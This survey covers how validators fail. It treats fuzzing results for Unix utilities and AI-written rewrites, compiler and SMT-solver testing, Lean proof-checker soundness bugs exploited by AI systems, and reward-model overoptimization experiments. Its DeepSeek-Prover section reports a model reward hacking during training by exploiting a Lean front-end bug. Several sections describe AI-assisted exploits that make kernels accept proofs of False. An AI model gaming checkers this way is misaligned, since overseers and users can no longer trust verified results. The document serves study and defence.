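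Three decades later, Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment with updated versions of the same simple tools. Random input made 9 of 74 utilities crash or hang on Linux (12%), 12 of 76 on MacOS (16%) and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD (19%). These rates were somewhat higher than in the group's studies of 1995, 2000 and 2006. The failing programs included widely used shells, a debugger and the build tool make. Some of the bugs were years old, although the fuzzing tools were public.

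Rewriting a program in a safer language can prevent many memory errors, but other kinds of bug remain. In these tests, 3 of 14 utilities rewritten in Rust hung, compared with 1 of the 14 standard versions.

Maintainers may also know about a flaw and leave it in place. Shafique and colleagues fuzzed ten Linux utilities, along with new versions that AI agents had written from the documentation. One crash came from an error that Miller's group had reported in 2022 in a shared command-line editing library. Several other failures came from a GNU library for matching text patterns. On some unusual patterns, its memory use can double with each added symbol, so even a short pattern can require more than 100 GB. The library's maintainers have known about this for years, and their security policy classes it as a bug rather than a vulnerability.

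The tests exposed 19 distinct failures in the human-written programs and 5 in the AI-written ones. AFL++ found 17 of these 24 failures and simple random testing found 11, including 4 that both methods found.

These counts include only crashes and hangs, so a program can do well by offering fewer features. The AI-written shell avoided one crash by rejecting the construct that triggers it as a syntax error. The AI-written file-transfer program avoided another by discarding non-ASCII characters.

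Ordinary tests can have similar gaps. The AI-written version of `make` passed every test that the agents had generated for it and went through more than 20 audits, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. Shafique and colleagues found this when they used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, and the repairs took about another week. Eleven options in the text viewer `less` did nothing, although the program passed 1,217 of its 1,221 tests. Some of the tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option had any effect.

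### The rising cost of each discovery

A fuzzer usually finds its first bugs quickly and then slows down. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied this by running two coverage-guided fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs for a total of more than four CPU-years. A tester with twice as many machines can find the same bugs in half the time, but each additional vulnerability takes exponentially more time to find. Böhme and Falk compare this to collecting baseball cards, where each new card is harder to find than the last.

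Brady and colleagues estimate that large programs have roughly equal numbers of bugs in each tenfold band of rarity, which would produce this pattern. Suppose a validator has ten bugs in each band. Ten times as much testing would reveal about ten more bugs, and a hundred times as much would reveal about twenty more. In Anderson's example, by contrast, all the bugs are equally rare, so the amount of testing needed to find each new one hardly rises.

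Developers can therefore fuzz a validator until new bugs almost stop appearing and still leave many rare ones behind. Anyone who searches after them also needs more and more effort to find each new bug. In the example with ten bugs per band, a searcher with a hundred times the developers' budget would find only about twenty bugs that the developers had missed, though a single one may be enough to cause a false accept.

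Böhme and Falk's results concern fuzzers that change inputs at random. An AI agent can also read the source code, look for suspicious operations and work out which inputs would reach them. Shafique and colleagues' agents did this in security audits before the fuzzing began. In the Unix program `less`, they found out-of-bounds memory reads, arithmetic overflows and more than 200 uses of uninitialized memory.

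When companies search for flaws with a better AI model and a larger budget, it is hard to tell how much each contributes. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that selected companies used to look for flaws in their own software. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend on an index of about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model exploits flaws. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 organizations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's program also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had reportedly already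 scanned, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

### Detecting wrong output from compilers

Users generally notice when a compiler crashes, but they may not notice a miscompilation, in which the compiler produces machine code that doesn't do what the source code specifies. A miscompilation belongs to the compiler's failure region, though it isn't a false accept, since the source code may be correct.

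To find miscompilations, a fuzzer needs some way to tell which output is right. Yang, Chen and colleagues used differential testing in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates a random C program that prints a number summarizing the results of its computations. The tester compiles the program with several compilers, runs each version and compares the numbers. If one number differs from the rest, the compiler that produced it is probably wrong.

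Differential testing only works if the program has a single correct result. The C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, which leave a program without a defined meaning. It also has 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several options. If a program's result depends on either, compilers can disagree without any of them being wrong. Much of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding such programs. Differential testing would also miss an error that every compiler made in the same way, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output.

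"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes a three-year project that reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. These included 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release until someone fixes them.

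Yang and colleagues found that frequent bugs can hide "one-in-a-million" ones, so testing went best when developers fixed the easy bugs quickly. Fixing a validator's common flaws can similarly leave a searcher more tries for finding the rare ones.

Differential testing with Csmith requires several compilers and artificial programs. *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, by Le, Afshari and Su, describes a way to test a single compiler, starting from existing code. Their tool, Orion, runs a program on a chosen set of inputs, records which statements never run, and deletes some of those statements at random. The new program may behave differently from the original on other inputs, but it must give the same output on every input in the set, so the two are "equivalent modulo inputs".

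One way to test a compiler is to compile two programs that should give the same outputs for a chosen set of inputs but may differ on others. The compiler has to produce code that works for all inputs, so it may analyse and optimize the two programs quite differently. If the compiled programs then give different outputs for one of the chosen inputs, the compiler has made a mistake. In eleven months, this method led to 147 confirmed bug reports for GCC and LLVM, most of them for miscompilations.

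Every compiler tested had correctly handled a program from GCC's own test suite, but a slightly changed version of it exposed one of these bugs in LLVM. Orion had deleted some calls that never ran, which made one function short enough for LLVM to merge it into the code that called it. Two optimizations then interacted badly and produced wrong machine code.

### Csmith and a verified compiler

Csmith's results were different for CompCert, a C compiler whose developers had proved many of its parts correct. Yang and colleagues found six miscompilation bugs in its front end, which the proofs didn't cover. They also found that CompCert's specification of the PowerPC processor set no limit on the size of a number in one instruction, although the real instruction has only 16 bits for it. CompCert sometimes produced numbers that didn't fit, but the assembler, which runs next, rejected them.

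CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs partly by extending the proofs to more of the compiler. By early 2011, Yang and colleagues had spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert, and the version then in development was the only compiler in which they could find no miscompilations with Csmith. CompCert had none of the optimization bugs that they had found in all the other compilers. Le and colleagues later tested CompCert with Orion and again found problems in the front end but none in the verified parts. They note, however, that CompCert supports only a subset of C and performs fewer optimizations than GCC or LLVM.

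CompCert's failures occurred where its proofs left something out or its specification was incomplete. Months of searching found no flaw in the proved code. A validator's designers could get similar protection for the parts they can specify and prove, but someone would still have to examine the rest.

### Compiler bugs in ordinary programs

By 2019, the project behind Orion had found more than 1,600 bugs in GCC and LLVM, including about 550 miscompilations. Some people thought any miscompilation bug could eventually cause serious harm, while others doubted that bugs found with artificial programs were worth fixing. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such bugs affected ordinary software.

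"Compiler Fuzzing: How Much Does It Matter?" studied 45 miscompilation bugs that developers had already fixed in Clang/LLVM, a compiler for C and C++. Fuzzers had found 27 of them, users had reported ten after their own code went wrong, and eight came from work with Alive, a tool for proving that LLVM's optimizations are correct. The sample excluded bugs that require unusual compiler settings.

For the ordinary software, they chose 309 packages from Debian, a free operating system. These contained over 10 million lines of code and included well-known programs such as the Apache web server. None was among the programs that LLVM's developers regularly used to test the compiler. For each bug, Marcozzi and colleagues examined every package in up to three stages:

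1. They compiled the package with a modified compiler that gave a warning when it reached the repaired code, and another when the conditions for the bug seemed to hold.
2. They compiled it with the versions of LLVM from just before and just after the repair, and compared the resulting binaries (the files of machine code).
3. If the binaries differed, they ran the package's own test suite on both. They also examined a sample of the differences by hand and tried to construct inputs that would make the two versions behave differently.

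The work took about five months of machine time. The table gives the results for the 309 packages.

| Source of the bugs | Bugs studied | Possibly triggered in some package | Changed some binary | Share of builds with a changed binary | Test failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csmith | 10 | 10 | 7 | 10% | 0 |
| Equivalence modulo inputs | 10 | 8 | 4 | 5% | 1 |
| Orange (fuzzers that focus on arithmetic) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1% | 0 |
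| Yarpgen (a fuzzer from Intel) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Alive | 8 | 2 | 2 | 7% | 0 |
| Users | 10 | 4 | 2 | 2% | 1 |

Twelve of the 27 fuzzer-found bugs changed the binary of at least one package, but ten of those twelve altered fewer than one function in a thousand. Across 8,284 successful builds, the 27 bugs changed 477 binaries and caused one test failure, in the command-line program Z shell.

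Marcozzi and colleagues found this surprising, so they repeated the analysis on SQLite, a database program with a much more thorough test suite. The new analysis produced a second failure. The compiler had translated SQLite correctly but had miscompiled one of its tests, so the test failed even though SQLite was working correctly. The 18 other bugs caused one failure, in the LevelDB database, and none in SQLite.

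These results largely support the assumption that a mature compiler's remaining flaws do little harm in ordinary use. When the researchers examined changed binaries by hand, they found that many of the changes did not affect the program's behavior. Developers had often fixed a bug cautiously, disabling some correct optimizations along with the faulty one. Other changes could cause an error only in very specific circumstances, some of which were impossible in practice.

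The results also count against dismissing a bug because it came from an artificial program. Of the 27 fuzzer-found bugs, 12 changed binaries, compared with 4 of the 18 others. In samples this small, the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the fuzzer-found bugs mattered less. Marcozzi and colleagues suggest that LLVM's developers had already fixed the bugs that affect common code, in which case the remaining bugs would be rare cases whether a user or a fuzzer found them first.

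The labels in LLVM's bug tracker were a poor guide to which bugs had the most effect. Bugs marked as release blockers changed the binary in 0.8% of builds, compared with 6% for bugs marked as normal and 3% for enhancements. This comparison is rough because only four of the bugs were release blockers, but it suggests that developers may struggle to judge a flaw's practical importance from its description.

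A bug that has no effect on ordinary programs can still be useful to an attacker, who can write code specifically to trigger it. Marcozzi and colleagues mention a 2015 demonstration in which Bauer and others used an LLVM bug to build a backdoor, a hidden way into a program. That bug was one of the five from the Orange fuzzers that Marcozzi and colleagues studied, and it changed none of the 307 packages that compiled successfully.

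### What the test suites could not show

Two binaries that pass the same tests may behave identically, or the tests may miss the difference. Marcozzi and colleagues could measure test coverage reliably for only 39 packages. The typical test suite ran 47% of the package's statements, and coverage ranged from 2% to 95%. About 13% of the test runs did not work because of testing infrastructure problems.

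Higher coverage helps, but running a statement doesn't test it on every value that could make it fail. Yang and colleagues added Csmith's programs to the test suites of GCC and LLVM and found that this didn't significantly increase how much of the compilers' code the tests ran. But Csmith had found bugs that those test suites missed.

How thoroughly the tests exercise the compiled code also matters. LLVM's own test suite compiled SQLite but ran only two small tests on it, and missed the bug that caused the second failure. SQLite's full test suite, with more than a thousand tests, exposed the bug.

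The study therefore gives good evidence about behaviour the packages' developers thought to test, and weaker evidence about everything else. It didn't measure effects on security or speed. Marcozzi and colleagues caution that a less mature compiler might contain more harmful bugs, which is relevant to new test suites and grading programs.

### Constraint solvers

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether any values of a formula's variables make the formula true. If so, the formula is satisfiable and the solver can output an example. Otherwise, it is unsatisfiable. To verify a program, an engineer can write a formula that is satisfied by exactly the inputs that make the program go wrong. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no such input exists and the program is correct.

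If the solver wrongly returns "satisfiable", it should also output an input that supposedly breaks the program. The engineer can run the program on that input and see that the program doesn't fail. A wrong "unsatisfiable" gives the engineer no input to test, and the verifier then reports that a faulty program is correct (a false accept).

Testing a solver is difficult because the tester doesn't automatically know the right answer for a random formula. One method, semantic fusion, combines formulas with a known answer into a new formula with the same answer. For example, it can join two satisfiable formulas, one containing a variable x and the other a variable y. It adds a new variable z, equal to x + y, and replaces some occurrences of x with z − y. The combined formula is more complicated than the originals but must also be satisfiable, so a solver that returns "unsatisfiable" has a soundness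 bug.

Another method, operator mutation, replaces one operator in an existing formula with another that accepts the same types of values, such as "less than" with "greater than". The swap may change the right answer, so the tester runs two solvers and looks for disagreements, as in differential testing of compilers.

People can also find soundness bugs without fuzzing the solver. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes one the company found while testing NAVe, its tool for verifying zero-knowledge programs. These programs let someone prove a statement without revealing the private information behind it, and some blockchains use them to protect digital assets. NAVe translates each program into equations over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements, and passes them to the solver cvc5.

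The bug was that cvc5 applied a rule for variables that are all 0 or 1 without first checking that they were. If n such variables are added with weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on, the total can't reach 2^n, so an equation that sets it to 2^n or more has no solution. If the variables could take other values, the equation did have solutions, but cvc5 could still return "unsatisfiable". One such equation could be enough to give the wrong result for an entire formula.

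TBTL noticed the bug when cvc5 returned "unsatisfiable" for a satisfiable formula during tests on a collection of programs. An author of that part of cvc5 confirmed it. The fix, merged into the main version on February 27, 2026, moved six lines of code so that the solver checks the variables before applying the rule.

This bug shows that normal work can sometimes produce a wrong "unsatisfiable". Researchers first described this part of cvc5 in 2024, so if nobody reported the bug earlier, that may be because people had used this part so little. The bug would have been more dangerous if an optimizer had written the programs and kept those that passed verification, because the optimizer could have repeated whatever triggered the faulty rule. One defence is to have the solver output a proof with each "unsatisfiable", so that a separate, much smaller program can check it.

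## Evidence from proof checkers searched by AI

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, which is why a small program can check a solver's work. Proof assistants rely on the same fact. People write theorems and proofs in a formal language, and the proof assistant checks every step. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are among the best known, and people trust them more than almost any other validator. Since 2025, AI systems have found ways to get past their checks, once as a by-product of training and several times because people were looking for flaws.

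### The layers of a proof assistant

Most of the cases concern Lean, where a mistake in any of several layers can let a false proof through:

- The statement is the theorem as someone has written it in Lean's language.
- The front end translates a readable proof into a long, fully explicit one. Users can extend or replace almost any part of this translation with metaprograms, which are programs that run inside Lean.
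- The kernel makes the final check of the explicit proof.
- Independent kernels repeat that check with separately written code. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.
- The runtime manages memory, does arithmetic and runs compiled code. The official kernel depends on it.

Errors in a theorem's statement are specification gaps, and no kernel can detect them. Rute (2025) reports in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that a set of test problems from the Chinese company DeepSeek included some that were false and some whose assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so even a perfect kernel will accept a proof that relies on contradictory assumptions. A checker that accepts one proof of False, a statement that is false by definition, can likewise be made to accept any theorem, so researchers usually demonstrate a soundness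 bug by proving False.

Errors in the front end usually do little harm, because the kernel should reject a bad proof wherever it came from. Kernels have a very good record in ordinary use. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, counts about one soundness error a decade in that system, while Rocq has had about one a year. Both rates depend partly on how hard people looked for errors. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a July 2026 post on Machine Logic, Paulson wrote that for all anyone knew, "a new and monstrous bug will be discovered tomorrow".

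The good record also depends on who writes the proofs. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, January 2026) presented a false proof that fooled two of Lean's checking tools by giving the kernel a malformed number. The Lean developer Henrik Böving replied that everyday Lean relies on its user being "kind and well intended" and takes shortcuts to run faster. Böving thought the resulting weaknesses were probably unfixable and that anyone facing an adversary should use a separate checker.

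The trick did not work on comparator, Böving's own tool for checking untrusted proofs. Comparator runs the proof in isolation, exports the result as text, then reads the text back and has the kernel check it. According to Reservoir, Lean's package registry, comparator guarantees that the proof establishes the requested statement, provided that the isolation works and the kernel is correct. If the user also turns on nanoda, a second kernel, only one of the two kernels has to be correct.

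The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stricter checks for possibly malicious proofs than for honest ones. It calls an attempt honest if the goal is to create a valid proof. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for proofs that pass the checker, which is a slightly different goal. A model's proofs may therefore need the stricter checks even if nobody intended to cheat.

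### A flaw found during training

At the end of April 2025, DeepSeek released a theorem-proving model called DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The paper *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest version solved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of formalized competition problems, and 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a harder collection.

The developers used Lean to train the model in two stages. In the first, they sampled proofs of unsolved problems and added those that Lean accepted to the training data. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems in every round. Each proof received a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not. If Lean accepted only one of the 32 proofs for a problem, that proof received a reward of 1, even if it was invalid, while the average for the group was about 0.03.

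Jiang (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, joined a discussion of the results on Lean's online forum. On May 1, another participant noticed that two proofs in the paper's appendix didn't seem to prove anything. Someone then rechecked all the published miniF2F proofs with Lean 4.9.0 and at first found no problems, but another user spotted an incomplete proof among them. The recheck had missed it because a fault in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had also used, left out a warning that the online version of Lean gave.

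The bug was in Lean's front end. Lean normally fills a gap in a proof with a placeholder and warns the user. In some unusual proofs, however, Lean 4.9.0 gave no warning and dropped the theorem without sending it to the kernel. DeepSeek's checking program received no error and counted the proof as correct.

Rute counted at least three such proofs, one for miniF2F and two that a smaller version of the model had written for PutnamBench. The miniF2F problem came from the half of the collection that DeepSeek had also used in training. Rute expected the correction to change the miniF2F score by at most one solution, but was more suspicious of the smaller model, which often used the trick that triggered the bug. Newer versions of Lean no longer had the bug, though Rute didn't know whether anyone had known about it before.

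Rute first called this a soundness bug, but withdrew the term after Patrick Massot, another participant, objected that the term refers only to the kernel. The kernel had made no mistake, since the theorem never reached it. But the validator used to train the model was the whole checking program, which wrongly accepted the theorem.

A standard command that lists a theorem's axioms, the assumptions it rests on, would have exposed the problem by reporting that the theorem didn't exist. Another tool, lean4checker, rechecks finished theorems with the kernel. On its own, it would have missed the problem because there was no finished theorem to recheck.

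This is the clearest case of a proof-checker flaw that training found without anyone looking for it. The evidence comes from finished proofs, not from records of the training run, so it doesn't show when the trick first appeared or how much reward it earned. But the bug gave the same result every time, and training can reinforce repeatable errors. A participant in the forum discussion predicted that any prover trained with reinforcement learning would use an exploit if it came across one, and advised laboratories to build the safest available check into training, even though it would be slower.

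Rute (2025) wrote in December that cases of AI exploiting Lean's quirks had been "rare so far". They became more common in 2026, when people began deliberately searching for flaws.

### Deliberate searches in spring 2026

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin spent about 72 hours directing Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, with tips from experts, in a search for soundness bugs. The search produced seven proofs of False in Rocq and two in nanoda, but none in Lean's official kernel. If each of the seven Rocq proofs used a separate bug, the search found as many in three days as people had found in about seven years. The expert tips make it hard to know how much the model would have found without help.

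The following month, another deliberate search tested software verified with Lean. Ten AI agents had written a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a program verified in Lean, using a Claude agent. Its author first removed the theorems and documentation because the agent might give up if it knew the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, including AFL++, for about 19 hours and wrote 48 test files based on known types of zlib flaw. It found no memory errors in the verified code in 105,823,818 runs.

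The search found two faults, both outside the code covered by the proofs, as with the verified compiler CompCert. The part of the program that reads archive files used the sizes stated in them without checking, so a small file could make it run out of memory. The other fault was in Lean's runtime, where an arithmetic overflow could make the program reserve far too little memory and then write past the end of it.

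Neither fault made Lean accept a false theorem. But the runtime fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. The official kernel uses the same runtime, so anyone who relies on the kernel also relies on the runtime's ordinary operations.

### The kernel bugs of summer 2026

On July 22, Lean's developers released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect comparator.

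Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The nearly century-old conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Both Lean's official kernel and nanoda accepted the "disproof".

According to *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), Kiran Gopinathan traced the proof to a bug in the kernel on July 28, and Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, submitted a fix the same day. De Moura commented that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are very good at exploiting soundness bugs in kernels.

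People involved in the debate about Lean's safety say that Kumar found the bug and knowingly used it to produce the false disproof, as part of the launch of a company. The company uses Candle, a verified proof checker that Kumar helped to write. Accounts that treat the disproof as an accident are mistaken. The case shows that a person working with AI could exploit the kernel, not that an AI system trying to solve the conjecture ended up with a false proof.

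The bug concerned nested types, such as a tree whose branches contain lists of smaller trees. De Moura explains the cause in a postmortem that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel converts a nested type into a simpler one before checking it. If the type's contents didn't use one of its parameters, the conversion dropped that parameter, and the kernel never checked what someone had supplied for it. The front end does check it, so a person writing ordinary Lean would have seen an error. Only a metaprogram that bypassed the front end could reach the bug.

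nanoda checked the parameter correctly, but the version that accepted the proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and the latest version of nanoda contained a fix. In the place that the official kernel ignored, the false proof had an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

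The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (August 10, 2026) lists twelve fixes and precautions, including the two July repairs. Three of the others fixed further soundness problems, one of which could also affect people using comparator unless they ran a second checker such as nanoda.

Version 4.33.0 still contained a bug that depended on a numerical coincidence. To check a proof, the kernel often has to test whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test can miss some equalities, so it may find that A equals B and B equals C but fail to find that A equals C. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal. After the first two comparisons, it could therefore accept that A equals C, which it would have rejected without them.

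The kernel also gave each expression a hash, a number calculated from its contents. It consulted the shared groups only if the two expressions had the same hash, which different expressions seldom do by chance. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* documents a false proof built so that the hashes matched at one stage of the check but not at another. As a result, the kernel generated a faulty rule for reasoning about a type and accepted a proof of False. If any match was missing, the same kernel rejected the type.

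Ordinary users would almost never produce this combination, but someone who knew the cause could construct it. The false proof also worked on Lean 4.28.0 and 4.29.1, versions from around the time of Stérin's search, so the bug was probably in the official kernel when that search found nothing there. Of the 18 programs listed on the test page, 12 rejected the proof, including nanoda and the repaired official kernel. Two other kernels, rpylean and nyaya, accepted it.

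Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the bug after adversarial testing with the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (September 14, 2026) describes the repair and notes that an OpenAI agent built two distinct exploits from the same bug. Selsam also reported two other ways to prove False, one in the kernel and one in the runtime. All three required deliberately constructed input.

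Another flaw surfaced in September, while the security company Trail of Bits was testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text function whose compiled version didn't match its logical definition. In an extreme case, the definition gave an empty text while the compiled code returned the whole original. Lean accepted both results, so it could prove that an empty text was not empty and, from that contradiction, Fermat's Last Theorem.

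The proof used an option that lets Lean treat the output of compiled code as evidence. The kernel was not at fault, and anyone who checked Lean's list of axioms would have seen that the proof relied on compiled code as well as the kernel.

These cases show that someone could construct a false proof that passed, but they cast no doubt on any particular theorem that mathematicians have accepted, because none of them identified one that relied on a bug. For example, Anthropic had recently announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 13 million lines of Lean code, and the false proof from Trail of Bits is no reason to doubt it. People can also recheck older proofs with repaired kernels.

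### How much independent kernels help

In March 2026, de Moura argued that independent kernels defend against soundness bugs, since a false proof would have to get past all of them. Kumar's proof got past two. In the postmortem, de Moura maintained that the defence still works, because the proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. However, people who rely on this defence need current versions of both programs.

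The protection from using two kernels depends on how the search works. Suppose two kernels have unrelated flaws, each triggered by one attempt in a million. A model that earns reward only when both kernels accept would need about a trillion attempts to hit both flaws by chance. A person who knows which kernels are in use can search for each flaw separately, which takes about two million attempts, and then try to combine them. Combining them may be impossible, but it worked in July because one kernel ignored a part of the proof that the other read.

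Independent programs can also share a mistake. The table lists five flaws in official Lean that mattered even when people checked proofs from outside sources, and shows what happened with nanoda in each case.

| Flaw in official Lean | Date of the release with the fix | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel didn't check an unused parameter of a nested type | July 28 | A week-old version accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug |
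| The kernel failed to recognize that some types might be propositions | August 10 | Protected users |
| The result of a comparison depended on earlier comparisons and on hashes | September 14 | Rejected the false proofs |
| The kernel treated some unclear terms as non-propositions instead of rejecting them | September 14 | Accepted the false proof |
| A counter in the runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | September 14 | Unaffected |

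The fourth flaw challenges de Moura's argument more than the July bug does. A mistake in the official kernel led to a false proof that nanoda also accepted, which suggests that nanoda contained the same mistake. Yang and colleagues saw no shared errors of this kind in unrelated C compilers, but kernels implement the same logical rules and their developers may copy one another's methods. Another Lean kernel, lean4lean, had the July bug because its code for nested types was ported from the official kernel.

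The runtime flaw is better evidence for using independent kernels. It affected only kernels built on Lean's runtime, so it couldn't affect nanoda, which is written in Rust. Exploiting the flaw required a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory.

These results show that a second kernel can stop many false proofs, and that it helps most when its developers used different methods and different underlying software. They don't measure how often nanoda would fail in general, because they cover only flaws that people found in official Lean.

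### Repairs to Lean and its checkers

Lean's developers fixed the July bug within an hour of Gopinathan's report. They merged a fix for the memory error behind the Trail of Bits proof in about three hours, and repaired the remaining mismatch five days after the report. Quick repairs help people who upgrade, but others can keep using a flawed version for months. DeepSeek was still using a July 2024 version of Lean when it released its model, although newer versions had fixed the bug that the model exploited.

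After the July case, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) promised more testing and more independent kernels and checkers. The September release made the official kernel check the reasoning rules it generates for each new type. It also raised the minimum version of an arithmetic library, because bugs in older versions could make Lean unsound in rare cases.

A kernel proved correct would be a stronger defence. Mario Carneiro and others are trying to prove lean4lean correct, using Lean itself. Nested types, the source of the July bug, are among the last parts they have to formalize. As the zlib case suggests, a verified kernel would still depend on its specification and on the software beneath it.

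Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, has taken a different approach with a tool called lean-inductive-models. It translates complicated types into simpler forms so a checker needs fewer special rules. The tool caught both exploits that OpenAI's agent built from the September comparison bug.

### A bet on human inspection

People may still notice a false proof that gets past every program. In September 2026, two specialists bet $256 on how well this would work. One has about eight years of experience with formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to check software, and the other writes and reviews Lean metaprograms. Both expect people to find more soundness bugs and AI systems to exploit them.

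The formal-methods specialist wins if, within a year, a flawed AI-generated Lean proof passes comparator and attracts attention, for example by claiming an important result. At least two experienced Lean programmers must examine the proof and take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. The flaw can be in Lean itself or in a subtly wrong statement of the theorem.

This specialist argues that theorem proving is an attractive task for reinforcement learning because a program can check every answer, and that such training repeatedly produces models that cheat. As models improve, their false proofs should become harder to recognize. The specialist has learned from experience in computer security not to assume that anyone can find every weakness.

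The metaprogrammer argues that an exploit that fools a kernel is likely to fail when someone examines it in another way. For example, writing the faulty type from Kumar's proof as ordinary Lean code immediately produces an error, and inspecting it in Lean's interactive display also goes wrong. Metaprograms that interfere with checking usually have to use a few distinctive commands, which reviewers can search for. Reviewers can also study the exported proof in a fresh copy of Lean without running the untrusted code.

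The metaprogrammer is more worried about a small exploit hidden in a very large proof, since AI systems can write far more code than people can read. The metaprogrammer admits having thought less about errors in the statement being proved, which could be especially hard to catch because every kernel might correctly accept the proof.

The earlier cases give some support to the metaprogrammer's view. Forum users questioned DeepSeek's proofs the day after the discussion began, and by that evening they had identified a bug in Lean as the likely cause. Gopinathan reported the kernel bug three days after Kumar published the false disproof, but reviewers who examined that proof could tell it was a cheat.

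However, neither case is a strong test. Kumar's proof was partly a publicity exercise, and DeepSeek's training did not reward making a false proof look convincing to a reader. If developers add a reviewer's judgment to the reward, training could favour false proofs that fool the reviewer as well as the kernel.

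## Controlled experiments on training against flawed graders

Unlike the DeepSeek case, a controlled experiment lets researchers follow how a model comes to exploit a flaw, because they know both the true reward and the proxy. They train the model on the proxy alone and score its output on both. Some experiments vary the optimization pressure, and others vary which flaws the model can reach.

### Optimizing against a gold reward model

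Chatbot developers often train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimize the chatbot to score well with it. The true reward is people's judgment, which is too expensive to collect throughout training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and most of these labels were used to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

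The proxy score kept rising as optimization continued, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the average gold score, in standard deviations above the starting model's average, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. α measures how much the model gains by moving away from its starting point, and β measures how quickly that gain shrinks as it moves further. Both constants depend on the method and the proxy.

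With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at four times the KL divergence of the peak. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues doubt that the second formula holds very close to the starting model, where its slope becomes infinite.

They chose the best-of-n formula from tests with up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it also predicted the results with up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). Dorner and colleagues proved that a small trial can't, in general, reveal how a validator will behave at larger budgets, but the proxies in these tests failed gradually enough for a small trial to be informative.

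Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the model could move further before its gold score fell. The size of the optimized model mattered much less, as models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much pressure different methods apply. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, although this may depend on the training settings.

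Gao and colleagues attribute the curves to two kinds of error in the proxy. Random noise makes part of each gain in the proxy score illusory, but under ordinary assumptions the gold score would still rise with the proxy score. They think the gold score falls mainly because the proxy is inaccurate on answers unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

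The experiment leaves out any difference between the labels people give and what they want. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3 series models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the formulas might not hold for stronger models.

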